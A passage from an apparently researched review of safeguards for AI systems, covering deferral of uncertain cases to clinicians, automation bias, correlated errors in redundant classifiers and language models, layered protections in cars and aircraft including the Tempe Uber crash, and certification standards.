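A doctor's usual accuracy is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the unusual cases that a deferral rule selects. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which people checked for animals. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. The researchers built a system that deferred the most doubtful 1% of photographs, and showed 80 of these to 198 people recruited online. Without any message from the AI, the recruits were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

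The comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, since the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half. But the pattern within the 80 is still worrying. Participants who did not see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is about what they would have scored by guessing.

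The earlier calculation for the screening example assumed that doctors would recognise all seven deferred patients with the common form. If they recognise 60% of them, they find about four, and sensitivity rises from 90% to 94% instead of 97%.

### Reviewers have limited time

Suppose one doctor takes five minutes on average to review a deferred scan, and so can review 12 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, the average time from deferral to decision is 1/(12 − a) hours, where a is the number of deferred scans arriving per hour. The average is 10 minutes at 6 scans an hour and 60 minutes at 11. At 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

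The cost r in the deferral rule therefore depends on how busy the reviewers are, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* argues. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) suggests allowing a higher error rate when reviewers are short of time, which makes the prediction sets smaller and sends fewer cases to review. But a patient screened on a busy day would then get a weaker guarantee than one screened on a quiet day.

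Reviewers may limit how much they check even if the software does not. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers check an AI output only if it seems risky enough, and they become more selective as the queue grows. Fatigue could also lower their accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts the deferral rule to an expert whose skill changes, though it uses only simulated experts.

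### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

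| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice, but its direction is consistent across studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for 84% of simulated breast cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the decline. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini also warn that clinicians can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

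Automation bias is an argument for withholding doubtful predictions, because nobody can lean on a suggestion that does not appear.

### What happens when clinicians learn that the AI is unsure

The most direct test of premise 3 so far is a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on 45 real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI, then six with it. About half saw every prediction, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

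| For the conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in omissions. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in omissions from 31% to 42% was. The paper suggests that some clinicians may have taken "defers" as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the diagnoses still shown, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that the message carried no opinion.

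The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. No real uncertainty score is that good, so premise 3 can fail even when premise 1 holds almost perfectly. The result also casts doubt on CoDoC's replayed decisions, which are based on the assumption that clinicians act as if the AI did not exist.

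Familiarity with such software may limit the rise in omissions, which was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it and 2 points among those who had. But the clinicians who had used it were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of familiarity, age and profession.

Bondi and colleagues got a better result from a simpler task, with one question per photograph and no other predictions shown. Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy. When they saw a wrong prediction and were not told that the AI had deferred, they were right 41.9% of the time. This experiment is evidence against Kompa and colleagues' suggestion that a system that abstains could still show its output to the doctor.

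A system can show how certain it is instead of refusing to answer, but the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of this approach. In one, showing certainty improved diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, explanations accompanying uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

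Other experiments measured attitudes more than decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see how certain the classifier was rated their own confidence at 7.82 when it was certain and 7.69 when it was not, so the warning barely changed their confidence. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines on spinal scans about seven seconds faster when they saw the uncertainty. They also rated their trust in the AI higher, at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, but greater speed and trust are improvements only if physicians still catch the errors.

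*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. A doctor given the set "pneumonia or cancer" cannot tell from it which is more likely, or whether to treat for pneumonia while testing for cancer.

### Who answers for a deferred case

One objection to deferral is that it moves liability to the clinician without providing the means to meet it. The doctor receives the cases most likely to go wrong, with the same scan, no new information and often no extra time, and the hospital's records may show that the software had found the case doubtful. Even researchers who design deferral methods acknowledge part of this: *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability and over-reliance on imperfect experts among the risks. (A later section deals with what the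 law requires.)

The usual argument for abstention is that an explicit refusal is better than a guess that isn't marked as one. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A doctor who receives an unmarked guess is not warned that the case needs extra care, and may be just as liable for accepting it.

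The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports this reply for unneeded treatments, which fell from 55% to 41% when a refusal replaced a wrong prediction, but not for omitted treatments, which barely changed (41% and 42%). Omissions are the more serious error in screening, and the objection still holds there unless the refusal comes with something the doctor can use, such as the reason for it, time to look again or a further test. A hospital that defers cases without such help should at least measure how often its doctors get them right during an ordinary working day before it counts their review as a safeguard.

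## Redundancy and the problem of shared errors

A second component that checks every case can catch the confident errors that deferral misses, but only if it does not make the same errors. The safety argument therefore depends on premise 4, that redundant components rarely fail together.

### Copies, variants and independence

Replication means running identical copies of a component. It protects a hospital against a broken computer, but two copies of a classifier will misread the same scan in the same way. Diversity means doing one task with components that differ in design, training data or evidence. Independence is a property of the results, and means that one component's failure on a case doesn't change the other's chance of failing on it.

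Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity does not guarantee independent failures. Separate teams may write quite different programs that still fail on the same inputs.

Developers use several models in three main ways. They can average the outputs, as deep ensembles do, let the models vote, or raise an alarm when the models disagree and pass the case to a person. The vote can follow the majority or a simpler rule, such as flagging a patient if either of two classifiers does. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tried averaging and an alarm on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using two versions of one network that differed only in numerical precision.

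| System | Correct | Wrong without warning | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 9,958 | 42 | 0 |
| Second network alone | 9,951 | 49 | 0 |
| Outputs added together | 9,963 | 37 | 0 |
| Alarm on disagreement | 9,933 | 21 | 46 |

The alarm halved the undetected errors but required 46 referrals. It missed the remaining 21 errors because both networks gave the same wrong digit. The problem is worse with a yes-or-no diagnosis, because two networks that are both wrong always give the same answer and so never raise the alarm.

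### A second classifier for the screening programme

Suppose the screening programme buys a second classifier of equal quality and recalls anyone whom either classifier flags, so it misses a patient only if both classifiers do. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the programme misses 1 of the 100 patients instead of 10, but false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people nearly double, from 495 to about 965. A healthy person now avoids a recall only if both classifiers are right, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

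The error correlation measures how far the misses coincide. For each sick patient, write 1 if a classifier misses the disease and 0 if it finds it, then compute the ordinary correlation between the two classifiers' columns of ones and zeros. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define the correlation between models' errors in much the same way. If each classifier misses a share p of the patients and the correlation is ρ,

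P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both classifiers miss a patient is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5 patients in 100. The table also shows the opposite rule, under which the programme recalls only people whom both classifiers flag. The table assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

| Error correlation | Missed, either may flag | False alarms, either may flag | Missed, both must flag | False alarms, both must flag |
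|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 965 | 19 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 730 | 14.5 | 260 |
| 1 | 10 | 495 | 10 | 495 |

The programme could also find more patients by lowering the first classifier's threshold, so adding a second classifier should work better than doing that. If the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the misses to 5.5 with a lower threshold would produce about 910 false alarms, compared with 730 for the correlated pair. Cutting them to 1 would produce about 2,700, compared with 965 for an independent pair. Correlation therefore removes most of the second classifier's advantage.

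Correlation matters even more when the components are reliable. If each component fails once in 1,000 cases, an independent pair fails together once in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises this to about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The errors of Doran and Reif's two networks had a correlation of about 0.53. Both networks were wrong on 24 images, and on three of these they gave different wrong digits. Independent networks with the same error rates would both be wrong on about 0.2 images on average.

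### Why separately built programs fail together

Those networks shared a design and training data, so their overlap is no surprise. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved the less obvious result that programs tend to fail together even if their developers never had contact.

Their model starts from all the programs that people might have written for a task. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of these programs that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random and separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

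P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other program has failed too.

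In the screening example, suppose any classifier a developer might build would miss 7.4% of patients with the common form (7 in 95) and 60% of those with the rare form (3 in 5). The miss rate across all patients then has an average of 10% and a variance of 0.013. Two separately built classifiers would both miss 2.3 patients in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if their errors were independent, and 1.8 of the 2.3 would have the rare form. The difference between the forms alone would create an error correlation of 0.15. Difficulty also varies within each form, for instance because some scans are blurred, so the real correlation would be higher.

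Majority voting can even do harm. With three such classifiers, a majority would miss 1.5 of the 95 patients with the common form instead of 7, but 3.2 of the 5 with the rare form instead of 3. Voting reduces errors on inputs that fewer than half the classifiers get wrong, and increases them on inputs that more than half get wrong. A vote among thousands would find every patient with the common form and none with the rare form. Overall sensitivity would rise from 90% to 95%, hiding the harm to patients with the rare form.

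### The Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program used simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

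A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had tested extensively. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs all failed.

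About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. The shared faults did not come from a common teacher either, since they occurred at both universities. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

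The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared errors, and Littlewood and colleagues report similar results from later experiments.

### What diversity still gains

The experiment also showed a benefit from diverse software, although engineers have often cited it as a reason not to use it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed with majority voting, and found that the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In an earlier experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance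 of autonomous Road vehicleS*, estimate that a diverse pair improves reliability by an average factor of 10 to 100, based partly on a programming competition with thousands of entrants.

These averages are a poor guide to the reliability of any one system. Some of the three-program groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so a hospital that buys two products cannot assume that its particular pair will perform as well as the average.

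Most classifiers also cannot achieve gains this large. The programs in the experiment failed on a fraction of a percent of inputs, which left room for a large improvement. Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of patients can reduce misses tenfold at most, to 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, misses fall only from 10% to 5.5%.

### Measured correlations between trained models

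Machine-learning models often have more in common than the students' programs did, because different developers may train them on the same public data. Li and colleagues, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, worry that several hospitals could prescribe wrong doses at the same time because their software was trained on similar data sets.

Li and colleagues trained different kinds of model on each of several data sets and compared the errors. When predicting house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations were strongest between models that used similar methods. Eight models that each lacked a different input still had moderately to strongly correlated errors. On photographs, the correlations were strong between networks of the same type but often weak between types. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted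 to classify financial news. The figures are rough because the image tests used only 500 pictures and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to measure how much combining diverse models could help. They tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three that can be formed from seven programs that locate cars and people in camera images. Their measure of coverage is roughly the share of objects that at least one program handles correctly. It is an upper limit for any voting rule, because no vote can recover an error that all the programs share. The table compares coverage with mean average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, under the best voting rule tested for each combination.

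| Detectors | Coverage | Accuracy score after voting |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Two YOLO versions (v8n and v5n) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Three YOLO versions | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Two unlike designs (FCOS and SSD) | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Three unlike designs (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD) | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Two unlike programs covered more than three similar ones. But little of this potential survived the vote. FCOS alone had an accuracy score of 0.57, so adding the weaker SSD made it worse. The best of the 56 combinations scored 0.593, barely above the 0.588 of the best single program, RetinaNet. High coverage means that some program is usually right, and a voting rule still has to work out which one. (A later section on cars and aircraft covers shared errors between different sensors.)

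### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest.

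Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were only 43% to 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell to about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. No combination did better than the best model alone.

The overlap was worse on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of its values. Counting joint failures on a test set can therefore understate how much two programs have in common.

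The results are similar when models answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one.

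Studies disagree on whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they shared a developer or an architecture, and also if they were more accurate. Nogueira and colleagues, who studied code, found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because the first study compared answers only where both models were wrong, whereas the second counted how often programs failed the same tests. Stronger models may fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Both studies used models that are weak by late-2026 standards, so neither establishes how today's best models behave.

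### Many reviewers, one source

Even models with unrelated weaknesses will fail together if they rely on the same wrong information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse groups of AI agents that need a set number of approvals before they act. For each group, they find the smallest number of faults that could get a wrong action approved. If three of five agents must approve, and three read the same outdated data feed, that number is one.

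A hospital might ask five agents to check a drug dose for a child whose record lists a weight of 70 kg instead of 7 kg. All five may approve a dose that is ten times too high, even if they run on five different models. Adding more agents does not help if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can be wrong together. One model that received the child's weight from both the record and a bedside scale would be better protected against this error, but not against a flaw in the model itself.

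He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, which do not show how often such failures happen in practice. The count of faults needed for such a failure also depends on a complete list of the shared sources. Two databases may look separate but copy their entries from a third, and discovering such a link can only lower the count.

### Making components fail differently

Developers can try to create diversity deliberately instead of hoping that it arises by chance. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to two development methods, A and B, for which different inputs may be hard:

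P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, diverse components can be better than independent ones. Suppose the screening programme adds a blood test that also misses 10 of the 100 patients, all of them with the common form. If the misses are otherwise unrelated, only 0.7 patients in 100 are missed by both the classifier and the blood test, and none with the rare form. A second classifier using the same scans would probably not do as well, because a tumour that looks like healthy tissue is hard to detect for any program that has only the image to work from.

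Changes that leave the evidence the same have had mixed results. In the code study, asking for a more creative solution hardly reduced the overlap, changing the programming language reduced it a little, and changing the model helped most. When three programs voted, the least correlated pair of models achieved 59% of the possible gain. Doran and Reif also paired one of their digit networks with a less accurate network of a different design. Undetected errors fell only from 21 to 17, while the number of images passed on rose from 46 to 152. The number of images that both networks got wrong stayed at 24.

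Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying the training data, model designs and software tools, and using sensors from different manufacturers. They also warn that diversity can disappear after an update. When they retrained a network that detects cyberattacks, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If another component also misclassified some of those cases, the update would have created new joint failures even though overall accuracy rose.

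### What premise 4 can rest on

To establish premise 4, a buyer needs to know how many sick patients both components miss. Neither separate development nor good accuracy figures for each component can show this. Ordinary use will not reveal it either, because nobody calls back a patient whom both have cleared. Knight and Leveson similarly criticised earlier researchers for assuming that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed, since they could not have noticed a shared error. The hospital needs test cases whose diagnoses come from another source, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up.

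With 100 such patients, a hospital could usually distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 5.5%. Stricter claims quickly become impractical to test. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

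Premise 4 is therefore most credible when the second component uses different evidence, as a blood test does, and least credible when it is another model trained on similar scans. Even with different evidence, the premise may hold for patients in general but fail for those with the rare form. A test set of 100 sick patients would include about five with that form, far too few to estimate how often both components miss it. To find 100 patients with the rare form, the programme would have to screen 200,000 people and establish the true diagnosis of those it cleared.

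## Layered safeguards in cars and aircraft

Dangerous joint failures are also hard to count in cars and aircraft because they are rare. Engineers in both fields therefore seldom rely on one learned component to check another. Instead, they surround the learned component with layers of other safeguards, such as different sensors, fixed limits on its commands and a simple backup controller.

### How the layers work

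A two-out-of-three voting system acts when at least two of its three components agree. Suppose three obstacle detectors make independent errors, each missing 1% of obstacles and raising a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports an obstacle | 0.0001% | 3% |
| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 3% | 0.0001% |

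A car that braked on any single report would miss almost nothing, but an emergency stop made in error can itself cause severe harm, as Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI*. The two-out-of-three rule, under which the car brakes only when at least two of three reports agree, keeps both missed hazards and mistaken stops low.

Sensors' errors are more plausibly independent when the sensors work on different physical principles. Cameras do badly in darkness and glare, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) does badly in dense fog, and radar is poor at telling shapes apart. Feeding all their data into one network loses some of this protection, because the network becomes a shared point of failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) adds that developers can test such a design only as a whole.

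A checker-and-fallback design, often called Simplex, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The checker lets the complex controller act only if the simple one could still recover from the result. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the well-tested control laws of the older Boeing 747.

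Rueß and Burton express what a fallback must achieve in set notation. If S is the set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings, and EB is emergency braking, then

EB(S) ⊆ S

In words, braking that begins in a safe state must never lead to an unsafe one. S is hard to define because nobody can list every situation that may arise on an open road.

Fixed limits on outputs are simpler still. A car can cap the steering angle at motorway speed, for example, so that a wrong command causes a small swerve instead of a spin.

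### One pedestrian, several layers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h at night, and 60 metres ahead a man is carrying a large sheet of plywood across the road. The camera network assigns a 55% probability to "road sign", 30% to "pedestrian" and 15% to other classes. The lidar detects a solid object, and the radar picks up a faint, slow-moving reflection. If the three sensors vote on whether an object is present, the result is correct even though the camera network's most likely class is wrong.

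Uncertainty estimates are used at three points, one of which is the choice of path. Suppose a classifier identifies an object as most likely a road sign but gives a 30% chance that it is a pedestrian. Software that used only the top class would expect the object to stay where it is, whereas software that used all the probabilities would slow down.

Another is the checker, which compares the distance to the object with the distance the car needs to stop. With a reaction time t of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 6 m/s², that is

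vt + v²/2a = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres

The checker might add two standard deviations of the measured distance as a margin. It would then brake at 25 metres if the standard deviation is 1 metre, and at 33 metres if it is 5.

If a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the image, the car can slow to 30 km/h, which cuts its stopping distance to 10 metres.

The checker will not brake for a man in the lane if the perception software never reports him. Formal verification does not help, because the proof covers how the checker handles its inputs, not whether they are complete. If the controller uses the same list of objects, one omission makes both fail, which is a common-cause failure. A checker with its own radar, set to brake for any object in the lane, would give better protection.

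### Tempe: layers that were switched off

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 nominally had most of these layers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report describes what happened to each.

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Radar and lidar | Detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Classification and path prediction | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch |
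| Uber's own emergency response | Held back for one second after the system recognised the danger |
| Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking | Disabled by Uber while its own system was driving |
| Human operator | Looking down towards a phone |
| Second person in the car | Removed by Uber some months earlier |

At about 70 km/h, a car travels 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped this one in about 28 metres. But the software did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate hard braking could still have cut the impact speed to roughly 27 km/h, but Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second because false alarms were common. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

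Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

No component treated the object's changing classification as a sign of uncertainty. Uber had also disabled or delayed the automatic safeguards because it relied on the operator, so the human and automatic safeguards failed for a shared reason. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking system on. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

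### What the standards accept

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Its second edition dates from 2018. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers meet a level D requirement with two level B components if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent.

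A learned detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. These documents mainly prescribe processes and arguments, and none sets a minimum accuracy for detecting pedestrians. Gottschalk and colleagues criticized German legislation in 2021 for specifying the sensing equipment but not how well the AI had to perform.

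Aviation is more restrictive. Its assurance levels are in the reverse of the order used for cars, with A for components whose failure could be catastrophic and D for those whose failure would have minor effects. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said it would initially accept no machine learning at levels A and B. It also ruled out lowering the level of items inside a learned component, so developers cannot give two networks there lower levels on the grounds that each backs up the other.

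In the same paper, EASA expects monitors that detect inputs outside the conditions the component was designed for, and functions that keep the aircraft safe when such inputs occur. It acknowledges that this monitoring is much harder for images than for simple measurements. The monitors may use uncertainty estimates. If a design relies on redundant components, EASA wants the developer to check that their errors are uncorrelated.

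In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency was still moving towards such requirements.

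EASA (2026) opened a new draft of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and operations with no human present, but it does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

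A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to bring the two approaches together. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's page for the European drafting group, *WG 114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

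In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which the Tempe crash illustrates.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much driving it would take to prove that a car's perception software is safe enough. Germany had 4 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million. They assumed the public would want automated cars to be ten times safer, and that perception errors could account for half the remaining risk. These assumptions give a target of one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres, or p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre.

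If the true rate is p, the chance of driving N kilometres without such a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, this chance must be at most 5%:

N ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p = 15 billion kilometres

Even this holds only if no fatal failure occurs during the test. People would also have to label the images so that the software's output could be checked. At one image every ten metres, there would be 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. These figures are based on the study's most favourable assumptions, and the least favourable ones require about 15,000 times as many images.

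Redundancy looks like a way out. Suppose two perception systems work in parallel, and a fatal failure occurs only if both fail. If their failures are independent, each may fail once in 71,000 kilometres, because the square of that rate is the target. Testing both to the required confidence takes only about 520,000 kilometres. If their failures have a correlation ρ, however, the formula from the previous section gives approximately

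P(both fail) ≈ ρp_sub + p_sub²

where p_sub is the failure rate of each system. At such low rates the first term dominates, with a large effect on the testing needed.

| Design | Each system may fail once in | Total test distance |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5 billion km | 15 billion km |
| Two systems, correlation 0 | 71,000 km | 0.52 million km |
| Two systems, correlation 0.01 | 50 million km | 370 million km |
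| Two systems, correlation 0.25 | 1.25 billion km | 9.2 billion km |
| Two systems, correlation 0.6 | 3 billion km | 22 billion km |

The distances assume a separate test for each system, so a highly correlated pair needs more driving than a single system. Testing both systems on the same drives would halve the distances for pairs.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how strongly errors correlated between real networks, using small ones that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs, not traffic scenes. When two networks learned from the same images, their errors correlated at 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered these correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The researchers could force the correlation for letters below 0.3 during training, but accuracy fell from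 91% to about 72%.

Another experiment imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation fell substantially, to about 0.24, but was still far above 0.01. All five networks were wrong at once on about 3% of the digits, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

The researchers sorted the photographs into eight groups by how uncertain a pair of networks was about each one. For separately trained networks of different designs, the error correlation was 0.23 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 in the most confident one. Confident errors are rare, so the 0.99 figure is rough, but it suggests that a second network helps least with the errors that an uncertainty score also misses.

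The experiments are old and simple, and camera, lidar and radar differ from one another more than five views of a digit do. But the arithmetic applies to any pair of systems, and so does the study's finding that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The check for uncorrelated errors that EASA requests is therefore feasible at modest failure rates but not at the lowest ones. Showing that a system meets the National Academies' goal of extremely low risk has to rely partly on arguments about design, as it already does for conventional aircraft.

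### Evidence from driverless fleets

Driverless cars now provide more evidence than any test programme could. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

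This is good evidence that a complete stack of sensors, learned components and fallbacks can outperform human drivers where Waymo operates. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but the differences are too large to be explained by small errors in the estimates for human drivers. The figures do not measure how much each layer contributes, and they may not apply to other cities, weather or software versions, which is the limit described in premise 5.

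The evidence is also much weaker for deaths than for injuries. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause one or two deaths in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than that average.

### A car can stop

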